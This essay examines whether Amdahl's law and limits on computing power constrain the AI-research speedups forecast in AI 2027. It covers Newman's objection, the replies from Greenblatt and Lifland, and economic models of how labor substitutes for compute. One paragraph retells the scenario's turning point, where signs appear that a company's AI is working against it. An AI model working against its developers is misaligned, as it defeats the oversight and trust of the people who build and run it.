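# "AI 2027 is a bet against Amdahl's law": bottlenecks on AI-driven research speedups

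## The AI 2027 forecast and Newman's objection

AI companies use their own models in AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better models. If better models speed up this work and so bring the next models sooner, progress could compound. Forecasters have long argued about how far this could go. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, forecast that AI would multiply the pace of AI research by factors rising from 5 to 2,000, fitting more than a century of human work into about a year. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, objected that such speedups run into Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering: if only part of a fixed job gets faster, the rest limits the speedup of the whole.

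The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which OpenBrain, a fictional American company, automates its own research during 2027 and has superintelligence by December. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style, according to the project's *About Us*. In *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), one of several technical supplements to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the length of "takeoff", the period between AI that automates AI research, wholly or in large part, and superintelligence. Lifland recalled in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that this supplement helped space out the story's milestones but otherwise mainly explained the team's reasoning.

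### How the forecast works

Kokotajlo and Lifland start from a superhuman coder (SC), an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, about 30 times faster and in many copies. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) does the same for the best human researcher's whole job, including choosing experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is vastly better than any human at that job. They define the step from SAR to SIAR as twice as large as the step from an AI equal to the company's median researcher to the SAR. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

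AI 2027 makes two estimates for each stage between two milestones. The first is the human-only time, which is how long humans would need to cross the gap without AI help or more computing power for training. The second is the progress multiplier, which is the number of weeks of unaided human progress on AI software that one week with AI would equal. Dividing the human-only time by the multiplier gives the calendar time. The AI Futures Project explains that the multiplier is all-inclusive, so it covers the time that experiments take to run as well as the thinking and coding.

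| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to next milestone, median (80% range) | Simulated median time to next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5 | 4 years (1.5 to 10), after a 15% chance of zero | 0.3 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| SAR | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 0.3 years | July 2027 |
| SIAR | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 0.16 years | November 2027 |
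| ASI | 2,000 | – | – | April 2028 |

The multiplier grows during the work, so dividing by a single value is not accurate. Nineteen years of work would take about nine months at a multiplier of 25 and four weeks at 250. Kokotajlo and Lifland let the multiplier rise exponentially from 25 to 250, which gives 19 × (1 − 25/250) / (25 × ln 10), or 0.30 years, for the median case. This matches the median of their simulation. The three stages from SC to ASI take about a year in total. The 80% range for ASI runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

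The human-only times come from judgment and a little arithmetic. For the first stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first SC already qualifies as an SAR, and a 25% chance that it lacks only skills that new training environments could teach in about two years. They assigned the other 60% to harder obstacles, either more expensive training or an unsolved scientific problem, which they guessed would take humans about five years to overcome.

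For the second stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies the value of an AI's work by the same amount. Suppose the field has put in ten years of effort by the time an AI matches the company's median researcher, and needs five more to reach the SAR. Effort has then grown by a factor of 1.5. The gap from the SAR to the SIAR is twice as large, so effort must grow by that factor twice more, from 15 years to 33.75. The difference is the 19 years in the table. The same formula explains why the range is so wide. They gave the five years an 80% range of 1 to 25. Using 1 gives about 2 years for the whole stage, and using 25 gives nearly 400. The last stage extends this calculation and compounds its uncertainty; they thought the upper end of a million years was probably too high.

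The multipliers are even less certain. AI 2027 puts the coding speedup from an SC at about 100 times, which is a guess, but gives it a multiplier of only 5 because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and interpret the results. Most of the gain is indirect, since nearly instant coding would let a company concentrate its computing power on the most important project, run smaller experiments and waste fewer of them on bugs. The forecast therefore already includes some Amdahl-style reasoning at its first milestone. The higher multipliers rest largely on small surveys of AI researchers and extrapolation from them.

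The dates assume an SC in March 2027 because that is when the story has one, so they are not a prediction that ASI will arrive in 2027. Even on that assumption, the median date for ASI is four months later than the story's. The AI Futures Project later added a note that 2027 was its most likely single year for AGI, meaning AI of roughly human ability across the board, and that its medians were somewhat later. According to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, and Lifland did not expect even the SC until 2030. These dates have since moved both later and earlier. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the team's next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened its timelines slightly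 more.

During 2027, the AIs in the scenario go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. The AI Futures Project called this pace "roughly our median guess", but allowed that it could be about five times slower or faster. Newman's objection concerns this pace, whatever year the takeoff begins.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the underlying argument in 1967, about machines that split a program among many processors. Its usual form is

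S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time spent on the part that gets faster, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the speedup of the whole job. In a 100-hour job where 90 hours can be sped up, p is 0.9. If s is 10, those 90 hours become 9 and the job takes 19 hours, a speedup of 5.3. If s is 100, the job takes 10.9 hours, a speedup of 9.2. The other 10 hours remain however large s gets, so the speedup can never exceed 10.

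For a speedup of S, the formula allows at most 1/S of the work to stay at its old speed, even if everything else takes no time. That limit is 4% for a 25x speedup, 0.4% for 250x, and 0.05% for 2,000x. In a working year of 2,000 hours, these shares come to two weeks, one day and one hour.

Real limits would be tighter, because the accelerated work would still take some time. If that work ran 30 times faster, a 25x overall speedup could happen only if no more than about 0.7% of the work, or some 14 hours a year, stayed at the old pace.

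### What Newman argued

Newman co-founded Writely, the startup that became Google Docs, and is chairman and president of the Golden Gate Institute for AI. He was one of several hundred people who reviewed the scenario before it came out. He made his objection in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. He thought the forecast was the best researched case for short timelines and a better model than he could have built. But he noticed that nearly everything in it depends on the multipliers, without which the path to ASI takes more than a century.

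Newman argued that multipliers of that size are possible only if almost every detail of AI R&D can go faster. He doubted this because the work is so varied. Besides designing, running and analysing experiments, people at AI companies collect and clean data, build evaluations, manage training runs, test for safety and try out new models to see how they feel to use. He expected the list to grow. Training a model for legal analysis or business planning may need its own ways of generating data and judging answers, probably with experts from those fields. Some of these activities will take longer to automate than others, and a company that cannot tell good output from bad on some fuzzy task will struggle to improve its models at that task, however fast the rest of its research goes.

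Newman also drew on his experience as an engineer, writing that Amdahl's law often begins to limit gains when someone tries to make a system just twice as fast. He called projecting a factor of 2,000 "pricing to perfection". Kokotajlo and Lifland had foreseen the objection and answered that better choice of experiments could make up for slow work elsewhere. Newman replied that overall progress is not simply the product of progress in each activity. He added that good judgment about experiments is an advanced skill, likely to come well after the ability to carry them out.

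In the comments on the post, a reader wondered whether Amdahl's law might instead favor a large speedup. Perhaps human research is slow because of one step that humans are bad at, and an AI that excelled at this step would remove the bottleneck. Newman replied with an example in which AI R&D consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload. AI becomes vastly superhuman at 150 of them, including any that humans do badly, and moderately superhuman at 40 more. At the last ten it is little better than a human, or worse. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can speed up at most 100 times. Newman granted that the example was too simple, since choosing experiments very well could compensate for some slowness in coding and running them.

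The numbers in the example are invented, so it illustrates the logic of the objection but doesn't measure anything. Its ceiling of 100x rules out the multipliers of 250 and 2,000 but not the SAR's 25x. The example also assumes that an AI can qualify as a superhuman researcher while remaining poor at ten of the things that researchers do. Newman gave up that reading of the milestones, along with this form of the argument, in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*.

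How much a ceiling would matter for takeoff depends on its height. If a bottleneck held AI R&D at 25 times the human pace from the SAR onward, the stage from SAR to SIAR would take 19/25 of a year and the stage from SIAR to ASI would take 95/25 years, about 4.6 years in all. The simulated medians for the same two stages add up to 0.46 years. If the multiplier instead climbed from 25 and stopped at 100, as in Newman's example, the two stages would take about 1.3 years. These figures are arithmetic on medians, not a forecast. They take the human-only times as given and ignore the enormous ranges around them.

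Still, the difference between six months and four or five years matters in practice. In the scenario, a rival Chinese project is only a few months behind OpenBrain when signs appear that OpenBrain's AI is working against it, and a committee of officials and company leaders must decide whether to slow down. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the problem in two or three months, but had trouble making one realistic. A lower ceiling on research speedups would leave more time between a first alarming result and superintelligence, though people might not use that time well.

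Newman raised three other objections in the post. The first was that the forecast treats R&D as a loop of choosing and running experiments, which leaves out much of the work. The Amdahl argument relies on this premise, but the premise also implies a later start, because the hardest activities would delay the milestones themselves. The second was that the forecast measures AI ability mostly on tidy, self-contained software tasks. People tend to build benchmarks from tasks that are easy to grade, and these are also easy to train on, so high scores may hide a wide gap between AI's ability on such tasks and its research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The third was Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than expected, even after allowing for Hofstadter's law. Building ASI would be extremely complex, and Newman saw no reason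 why a plan for it in a few milestones should avoid the usual delays.

He also proposed ways to find out who was right. In 2025, AI could already do some tasks, such as writing a simple video game, in a fraction of the time a person would need. Newman therefore wanted to track the share of AI R&D tasks that AI speeds up by a factor of 1.1, 1.5 or 2. Even a modest gain, if it spread steadily to more kinds of work, would count against his objections. Large gains that stayed within a fixed set of tasks, or that still needed as much human supervision as before, would suggest that the forecast was too optimistic. He wanted the same comparison for jobs outside AI research, because the final stage, from SIAR to ASI, requires superhuman skill at everything else. Both tests need a list of what people in AI R&D do, and Newman knew of no serious attempt to write one.

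## The replies, and what Newman conceded

Kokotajlo and Lifland had heard versions of the Amdahl argument before Newman made it, and their takeoff supplement includes a short answer. In the version they describe, some task, such as gathering data from people, takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, so research can't go more than ten times faster. They replied that a company's goal is to build better models, not to complete a fixed list of today's tasks, and that it may need far fewer experiments if it picks better ones.

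### Better experiments instead of faster ones

As an example, they imagined an AI that is far better than humans at choosing experiments but worse at carrying them out. Suppose carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, and the AI does nothing to shorten it. Amdahl's formula then allows a speedup of at most 2. A team that used to spend 20 hours a week choosing experiments and 20 hours carrying them out could spend all 40 carrying them out, and would run twice as many. But if the team also learned three times as much from each experiment, it would learn six times as much per week. Amdahl's formula doesn't include this gain because it is based only on hours.

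Kokotajlo and Lifland consider a factor of three realistic. In their small survey of people who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the median answer was that a company would progress 3.25 times faster if everyone had the research taste of its best researcher rather than its median one. They used this figure to get their multiplier of 250 for the SIAR. An SIAR is two such steps above an SAR, so they multiplied the SAR's 25 by 3.25 squared, or about 10. They guessed that taste could eventually improve at least 1,000-fold beyond the best humans.

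Newman replied that progress is not a simple product, which is easiest to see in tasks where good answers are hard to recognize. If a company needs lawyers to grade a model's legal advice, better experiments may leave them fewer answers to grade, but the lawyers won't read any faster.

He also expected good research taste to arrive late, and the forecast partly supports him. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that AI would learn to implement experiments before it learned to choose them, because coding data is plentiful and code is easier to check. The AI in their counterexample therefore has roughly the opposite strengths to their superhuman coder, so the example supports their argument most for the later milestones.

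In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Lifland granted that Newman's objection was more sophisticated than the one the forecast had addressed, but he disagreed about the timing. Coding is easy to train because tests can check the result, but he thought this advantage shrinks as tasks get longer. A coding project that takes a person months has few intermediate results that a test can check, and its goals are often vague, so an AI that can handle such projects should be close to handling fuzzier work. Lifland also regarded taste as one fairly general skill, and asked Newman for examples of research activities that would need different kinds of taste.

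Another commenter pointed out that whether taste comes late depends on how an AI acquires it. If the AI has to run many experiments first, Newman is probably right. If it can learn from a company's research logs or from interviews with its staff, taste might come sooner. Lifland mentioned some early signs that AI could do research management, but told readers to treat them with caution. The counterexample defeats the simple version of the objection, but it doesn't establish that taste will improve enough, or soon enough, to make up for everything else that stays slow.

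### Greenblatt's reply

The AI 2027 team answered Newman a few weeks after the forecast came out, in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a roundup on the AI Futures Project blog. The team summarized Newman's post in one paragraph, then endorsed a comment by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. It quoted most of the comment and added no argument of its own.

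Scott Alexander noted in *AI Futures Blogging And AMA*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that he wrote or co-wrote the post. He wasn't speaking only for himself, but in the blog's *Open Thread 412*, in December 2025, he stressed that he was not an employee or representative of the project and just rewrote some of its drafts. He still agreed with its forecasts, with slight caveats. Greenblatt's argument is the one to examine.

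Greenblatt started with pure mathematics, assuming for simplicity that it gains nothing from computing power. He imagined emulations of the 1,000 best mathematicians, with a billion copies of each, all running at 1,000 times human speed, and expected mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times faster. Mathematicians also do many different things, but the emulations could already do all of them or could learn to, so the variety of tasks alone doesn't rule out a huge speedup.

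He argued that AI R&D would be in the same position once an SAR exists. An AI that still needed a human for some part of a researcher's job wouldn't be an SAR. Greenblatt suggested reading every milestone this way, as a claim about the AI's weakest relevant skill.

He then turned to Newman's example of 200 activities, in which AI gives little or no help with a leftover 1% of the work, so progress can speed up at most 100 times. Even if an SAR is only as good as a human at the leftover activities, and extra copies don't help, its speed lets it finish them in a thirtieth of the time. The leftover 1% then shrinks to 0.033% of the original working time, and the maximum speedup rises from 100 times to 3,000 times.

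A ceiling of 3,000 is above every multiplier in AI 2027's table, but getting close to it requires very large speedups in the other 99% of the work. By Amdahl's formula, that 99% must go 270 times faster for an overall speedup of 250, and about 5,900 times faster for an overall speedup of 2,000. Greenblatt expected the AIs to be running at about 100 times human speed by the time the multiplier reaches 1,000. At that speed the ceiling rises to 10,000, and an overall speedup of 2,000 requires the other 99% to go about 2,500 times faster.

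Newman replied that speed doesn't help where the AI's work isn't good enough to use. If AIs choose experiments badly, having many very fast ones doesn't help much, and people will still have to choose the experiments. He conceded that many attempts can sometimes make up for low quality, if there is a good way to pick out the best one. Greenblatt responded that this may well be true of the AIs that come before the SAR, but can't be true of the SAR itself. He suggested that Newman's real disagreement was either that the step from SC to SAR would take humans longer than the forecast's 1.5 to 10 years, or that the SC's multiplier was too high. Newman agreed that this was a fairly good description of his objection.

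Greenblatt agreed that a shortage of computing power for experiments could be a very important limit on an SAR. He thought anyone arguing for a low ceiling would have to argue from compute and show that better researchers couldn't work around the shortage. He guessed that much better taste and flawless implementation could make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful. He reasoned that the median employee of an AI company is perhaps ten times worse at using compute than the best one, so an AI two such gaps above the best employee would be 100 times better than that employee.

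That estimate is higher than the medians in the forecast's own survey, which were 6.25 for the same gap with all skills included and 3.25 for taste alone. Two such gaps give a factor of about 39 or about 10. Greenblatt thought that AI 2027's multipliers were too high, but also that its human-only times were somewhat too long. On balance he expected a somewhat slower takeoff than the one in the forecast, with a substantial chance of a much slower one. The AI Futures Project endorsed his argument against Newman, but that argument doesn't support the forecast's particular numbers.

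### The slow company

The pure mathematics example is a poor guide to compute bottlenecks because it leaves them out. A second thought experiment, from Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), includes them. It compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing power but very different staff. Greenblatt wrote most of the post.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
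|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Typical mix at a leading AI company after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| AI chips (Nvidia H100s) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp stands for a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp stands for the same company after it has automated its research. Its 50 years represent one calendar year in which the AIs work at 50 times human speed. AutomatedCorp's staff numbers and speed are close to AI 2027's estimates for the SAR. SlowCorp is the reverse case, with fewer and less capable people than NormalCorp, who work 50 times more slowly.

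Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve much less than NormalCorp, even with the same compute. Greenblatt guessed that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's total progress in a tenth of its year or less. If worse and slower staff would reduce a company's progress that much, he argued, better and faster staff should bring a similar gain. He put the speedup from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp at 10 times or more, with a best guess of 20. Anyone who expects automation to achieve little because compute is scarce has to explain why SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp, or why worse staff would slow progress much more than better staff would speed it up.

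Greenblatt and Lifland considered several such asymmetries. Extra workers bring diminishing returns, so they cut SlowCorp's staff by a factor of 5 but multiplied AutomatedCorp's by 50, treating each change as worth a factor of about three. A harder problem is that companies may already balance their spending on people and chips. A wheat farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the crop, while one with 100 times the usual water gains little. Greenblatt doubted that this mattered much for AI. Researchers in 2025 had over ten million times as much compute as in 2012, and there was no sign that progress depended on a narrow balance between researchers and compute.

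Readers objected to this in the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. One said that the scarce resource is the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, and that this number had not grown ten-million-fold. Many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones. Greenblatt suggested that an automated company could aim for smaller models and run many experiments close to that size. He estimated that this would mean using about 1,000 times less training compute, a loss equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The commenter found the strategy plausible.

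Another reader pointed out that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and too little time to finish a normal training run. It would flounder because today's methods suit today's ratio of people to chips, and a week is too short to invent new ones. AutomatedCorp would have 50 years of thinking time in which to adapt. The fair comparison is with a SlowCorp that had always worked under its constraints, and the reader had no idea how slow that company would be. This seems the better of the two criticisms. It means that some of SlowCorp's imagined handicap has no matching benefit for AutomatedCorp, so a tenfold loss for SlowCorp doesn't imply a tenfold gain for AutomatedCorp.

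Even at face value, a speedup of 10 to 20 is a little below the forecast's 25 for the SAR, and the example has no bearing on 250 or 2,000. Greenblatt and Lifland concluded from it only that if AutomatedCorp's multiplier exceeded 20, at least three years' worth of AI progress would probably follow within one year. When Greenblatt tried an earlier version of the example on Newman, Newman said that his doubts came from the work on models that isn't thinking about algorithms, writing code or analyzing data, and that changing the speed of researchers didn't affect that work.

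### Newman's concession

Newman summed up the discussion in a follow-up post. He had taken "superhuman AI researcher" (SAR) to mean an AI that excels at what people with that job title do, and had assumed that this excluded other work on new models. In the comments, Greenblatt had told him that an SAR would have to beat humans at basically everything except vision. (Greenblatt later softened this to being competitive with experts at nearly everything and better at the core of AI R&D.) Newman was startled and said he would never have guessed this from the forecast. Under the broader reading, he withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone.

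Newman still found the speedups hard to believe, though he said that this might be a failure of his intuition and that he had no strong evidence. He had doubts about how fast AI would improve at messy tasks, especially those where a computer can't easily check success. He also doubted whether research could speed up so much while supplies of compute, human-made data and expert help stayed roughly fixed.

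Newman also became less sure of Hofstadter's law. Lifland had told him that his own median date for AGI had moved from around 2060 to about 2031 in three years because AI kept beating his expectations. Newman accepted that a record of guessing too late is a reason to discount the law. But he thought that progress had also revealed how many details still separated AI from a capable worker, so AGI might be further off than it had seemed.

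### Where the definitions leave the dispute

Greenblatt's argument from definitions holds for the period after an SAR exists. An AI that does everything the best researchers do, 30 times faster, doesn't have to wait for humans to do any of the work, so Newman was right to withdraw the claim. But the definition doesn't make an SAR easier to build. If the term covers everything that researchers and engineers do, AI must master the last and hardest of their skills before the milestone, when work on that skill gets only the smaller speedups of the earlier stage. Newman thought the human-only time was too short if the definition was broad, and the multipliers were too high if it was narrow.

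Unless the first SC is already an SAR, the forecast's median is four years of human-only work between them. With the forecast's multiplier rising from 5 to 25, that work takes about five months. Twenty years of human-only work would take about two years, and each additional decade would add roughly one calendar year. A permanent ceiling of 25 on the multiplier would add about four years to the later stages. The human-only time would have to exceed 40 years to delay this stage by as much. Newman's objection still applies to the human-only time, but it has less effect there on the length of takeoff.

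Delays before the SC would count almost in full because AI help would still be weak, but they would postpone takeoff without lengthening it. Recent evidence points to faster progress in that earlier period. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Lifland's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, partly because AI had improved at long coding tasks faster than the team expected. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for their work. Coding is the kind of work AI already did best, so this progress is weak evidence of how long the step from coder to researcher will take.

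Greenblatt acknowledged that Amdahl's law still applies at the SC stage itself. With a 100x coding speedup, Amdahl's formula gives the forecast's multiplier of 5 if about 19% of the work stays at its old speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland reached 5 by estimating separate gains, without measuring that share or using the formula. They guessed at 1.5 to 3 times from concentrating compute, 1.2 to 2 times each from smaller experiments and from less waste, and 1.1 to 1.5 times from more informative experiments. They subtracted a little because copies of one AI share blind spots. Together these came to 5.8, and they settled on 5.

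These gains depend on a company changing how it works. If coding took half of researchers' time and nothing else changed, making it 100 times faster would make their work as a whole just under twice as fast. Greenblatt doubted that a smaller multiplier for the SC would change the forecast much, and the arithmetic supports him. With a starting multiplier of 2 instead of 5, the median four years of human-only work would take about nine months instead of five months.

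The computer scientist John Gustafson made a related point about Amdahl's law in 1988. People who get a faster computer usually take on a bigger problem instead of running the same program in less time. If a machine with 1,000 processors spends 1% of its running time on a part that only one processor can handle, it does 1,000 times as much work as a single processor could in the other 99%, and about 990 times as much in total. Amdahl's limit of a 100-fold speedup would apply if that part took 1% of the time on a single processor. Similarly, a company with nearly free coding might do research that would be impractical today, instead of doing today's research faster.

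Gustafson's result holds only if the slow part stays about the same size as the problem grows. A company that could set up its experiments once and then let AIs think about them for the equivalent of years would meet this condition. If each improvement needs another large experiment or another batch of answers from experts, the slow part grows as progress continues, and Amdahl's limit applies again.

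The definitions of the milestones don't settle which of these is closer to the truth. Kokotajlo and Lifland specified that an SAR works 30 times faster than the best researchers, but they left out time spent waiting for experiments and any other delay that isn't mental work. Lifland's comments to Newman suggest a similar gap for data. He wanted the milestones to cover everything that researchers and engineers at AI companies do, but preferred to treat data collection separately. The forecast assumes that AI-generated data will ease the shortage of data, and Greenblatt likewise thought that AI companies would eventually not need data from people. This prediction about training methods could be wrong even if an SAR meets its definition.

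## Models and surveys: does computing power set the limit?

Newman and Greenblatt both ended on the question of how far, if AI could do everything researchers do, better research labor could make up for a fixed supply of computing power for experiments. AI 2027's multipliers already include an answer, based on a few researchers' guesses.

### The polls behind the multiplier of 25

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the SAR's multiplier in three ways. Two of them gave 26 and 24, and they settled on 25.

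The estimate of 26 starts with a company whose researchers all work 30 times faster while its chips stay the same. Each researcher then has a thirtieth as much compute per hour of thinking. To judge how much this would slow research, Kokotajlo and Lifland used an informal Slack poll in which six AI safety researchers guessed how fast their work would go with a tenth of their compute. The median guess was 0.6 times the current speed. Research at leading AI companies probably needs more compute than theirs, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the figure to 0.4. They then extrapolated to 22% of the current speed with a thirtieth of the compute. Multiplying this by 30 gives an overall speedup of about 7 times.

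They multiplied the 7 by 3 because the company would also have 30 times as many workers, and by 2.5 because every worker would be as good as the company's best. They then roughly halved the result because copies of one AI share blind spots. This gave 26, with a 90% range of 8 to 139.

The estimate of 24 comes from an earlier survey of five current or former employees of frontier AI companies. They imagined 30 copies of each colleague, all working 30 times faster, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. Their guesses for the overall pace of AI progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this mean because only about half of AI progress comes from software, then multiplied the result by the same factor of 2.5.

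That shared factor makes the agreement between the two estimates less impressive. The factor comes from the forecasters' survey of eight friends, whose median answer was a 6.25-fold gap between a company of median researchers and a company of its best. A real company already has a mix of abilities, so Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed it had closed half of that gap. Because speedups multiply, half of the gap is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5. Without this factor, both estimates would be about 10.

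The third method multiplied separate guesses for each way an SAR could help, such as better debugging and smaller experiments. It gave 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland set aside as too high. They were probably right, but the SC's multiplier of 5 comes from the same kind of calculation, a weakness they acknowledged. The five employees' answers had the same problem, since their guesses for individual factors multiplied to an average of about 14, nearly three times their direct answer.

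The Slack poll's six answers are too few to estimate a multiplier precisely. They ranged from 0.2 to 1, and even if the six had been a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the median would cover nearly that whole range. Extending the lowest and highest answers to a thirtieth of the compute gives multipliers from about 3 to 30, compared with the forecast's multiplier of 7. A Twitter poll with 185 responses asked about increasing compute instead, and the median respondent expected ten times as much compute to make research between 1.2 and 2 times faster.

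The polls support a weaker claim, that cutting compute slows research less than proportionally. Even the most pessimistic of the six expected to keep a fifth of their speed with a tenth of their compute. But none of these questions can distinguish a multiplier of 25 from one of 5 or 100.

### How a compute ceiling works

Economists often describe the trade-off between two inputs with a formula that assumes a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

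Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is experiment compute, L is research labor and Y is the speed of software progress, all relative to today. The weight α sets how much compute matters, and ρ sets how easily labor can replace it. When ρ is negative, progress has a ceiling that no amount of labor can lift. With compute fixed and α at 0.5, the formula gives these speedups:

| ρ | 100 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
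|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 10 | 32 | No limit |

The formula in the first row is the same as Amdahl's law, with compute as the half of the work that never gets faster. The rows below it give weaker versions of the law.

An SAR workforce is 30 times faster and 30 times larger than the human one, so it supplies about 900 times as much labor before counting any gain in skill. In the table, a speedup of 25 from that much labor requires a ρ very close to zero. Speedups of 250 and 2,000 exceed the ceiling unless ρ is higher than about −0.13 and −0.09, respectively. Greater skill or a smaller α would increase the speedup. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.3, for example, raises the ceiling for a ρ of −0.4 from 5.7 to 20.

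The research group Epoch AI used this formula to argue that compute could soon stop an acceleration driven by software alone. Its example was an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, replied in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap AI software progress at between 2 and 100 times its current speed.

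Davidson doubted that these estimates apply to AI. They come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two, while automation would change it by many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates of ρ over longer periods are also closer to zero, perhaps because businesses eventually reorganize around the input they have most of. Fast AIs might reorganize research in weeks.

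Davidson also argued that progress depends on the number of experiments, which can grow even if the number of chips doesn't. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A skeptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models count. Davidson replied that the world's capacity for such experiments had shrunk over the previous decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good reply, but companies also hired many more researchers in those years, which may have hidden some of the slowdown from the reduced capacity.

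Davidson concluded that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, largely because he found the lower ceilings implausible. He based that judgment on conversations with AI researchers and on the same eight-person survey that AI 2027 used, so it is not independent support for the forecast. He thought the exact value in this range would matter little until labor had grown about 100,000-fold. It matters sooner for AI 2027, because 1,000 times the labor gives a speedup of 10 if ρ is −0.2 and 32 if ρ is 0. Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. He defined such an explosion as software gains worth at least 100,000 times more training compute, achieved within a year and without new hardware.

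### An attempt to measure substitution

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A stronger shift from people to chips in response would indicate that one can more easily replace the other.

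Whitfill and Wu measure how well labor can replace compute by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, labor replaces compute well enough that compute sets no ceiling. If σ is below 1, there is a ceiling, and software progress can explode only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu thought this unlikely, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

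When they treated compute as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58. When they instead used the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. These experiments became more expensive even as computing got cheaper, because the models grew so fast. If σ is zero, extra labor adds nothing without extra experiments. The same data therefore support either side of the argument, depending on whether the input is total compute or the number of these large experiments.

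Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a ratio from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the data can't show how companies respond when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu warned that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

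Other models assume an answer. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

### Limits to working in parallel

Even with plenty of chips, some work has to happen in order. Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, added this limit to the economists' models in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). In the usual models, a large enough research workforce can make technology advance at any speed. Trammell found this implausible and gave the example of a robot factory. Its productivity won't double in ten minutes however many engineers join it, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

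AI research has two limits of this kind. Many steps in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten each run as faster chips would. Researchers also have to coordinate so that they learn from each other's results and don't repeat each other's work. Trammell expected AIs to be much easier to coordinate than people, which could greatly increase how many can usefully work together. But the number would still be finite, and raising it is itself a research problem.

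If the tools for dividing up work improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual models hold. If they improve more slowly, an explosion takes longer, or research speeds up but doesn't keep accelerating indefinitely. Trammell thought automation would probably still lead to an explosion, and noted that almost nobody had studied these limits. He proposed giving the same research problem to larger and larger teams of AI agents to find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work.

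AI 2027 depends less on parallel work than many models do. In its estimate of a 26-fold speedup, having 30 times as many workers contributes only a threefold gain. The time each experiment takes is a bigger problem for the forecast. A one-week training run feels like 30 weeks to a researcher who thinks 30 times faster. The Slack poll asked about having less compute, which is not quite the same as waiting longer for each result.

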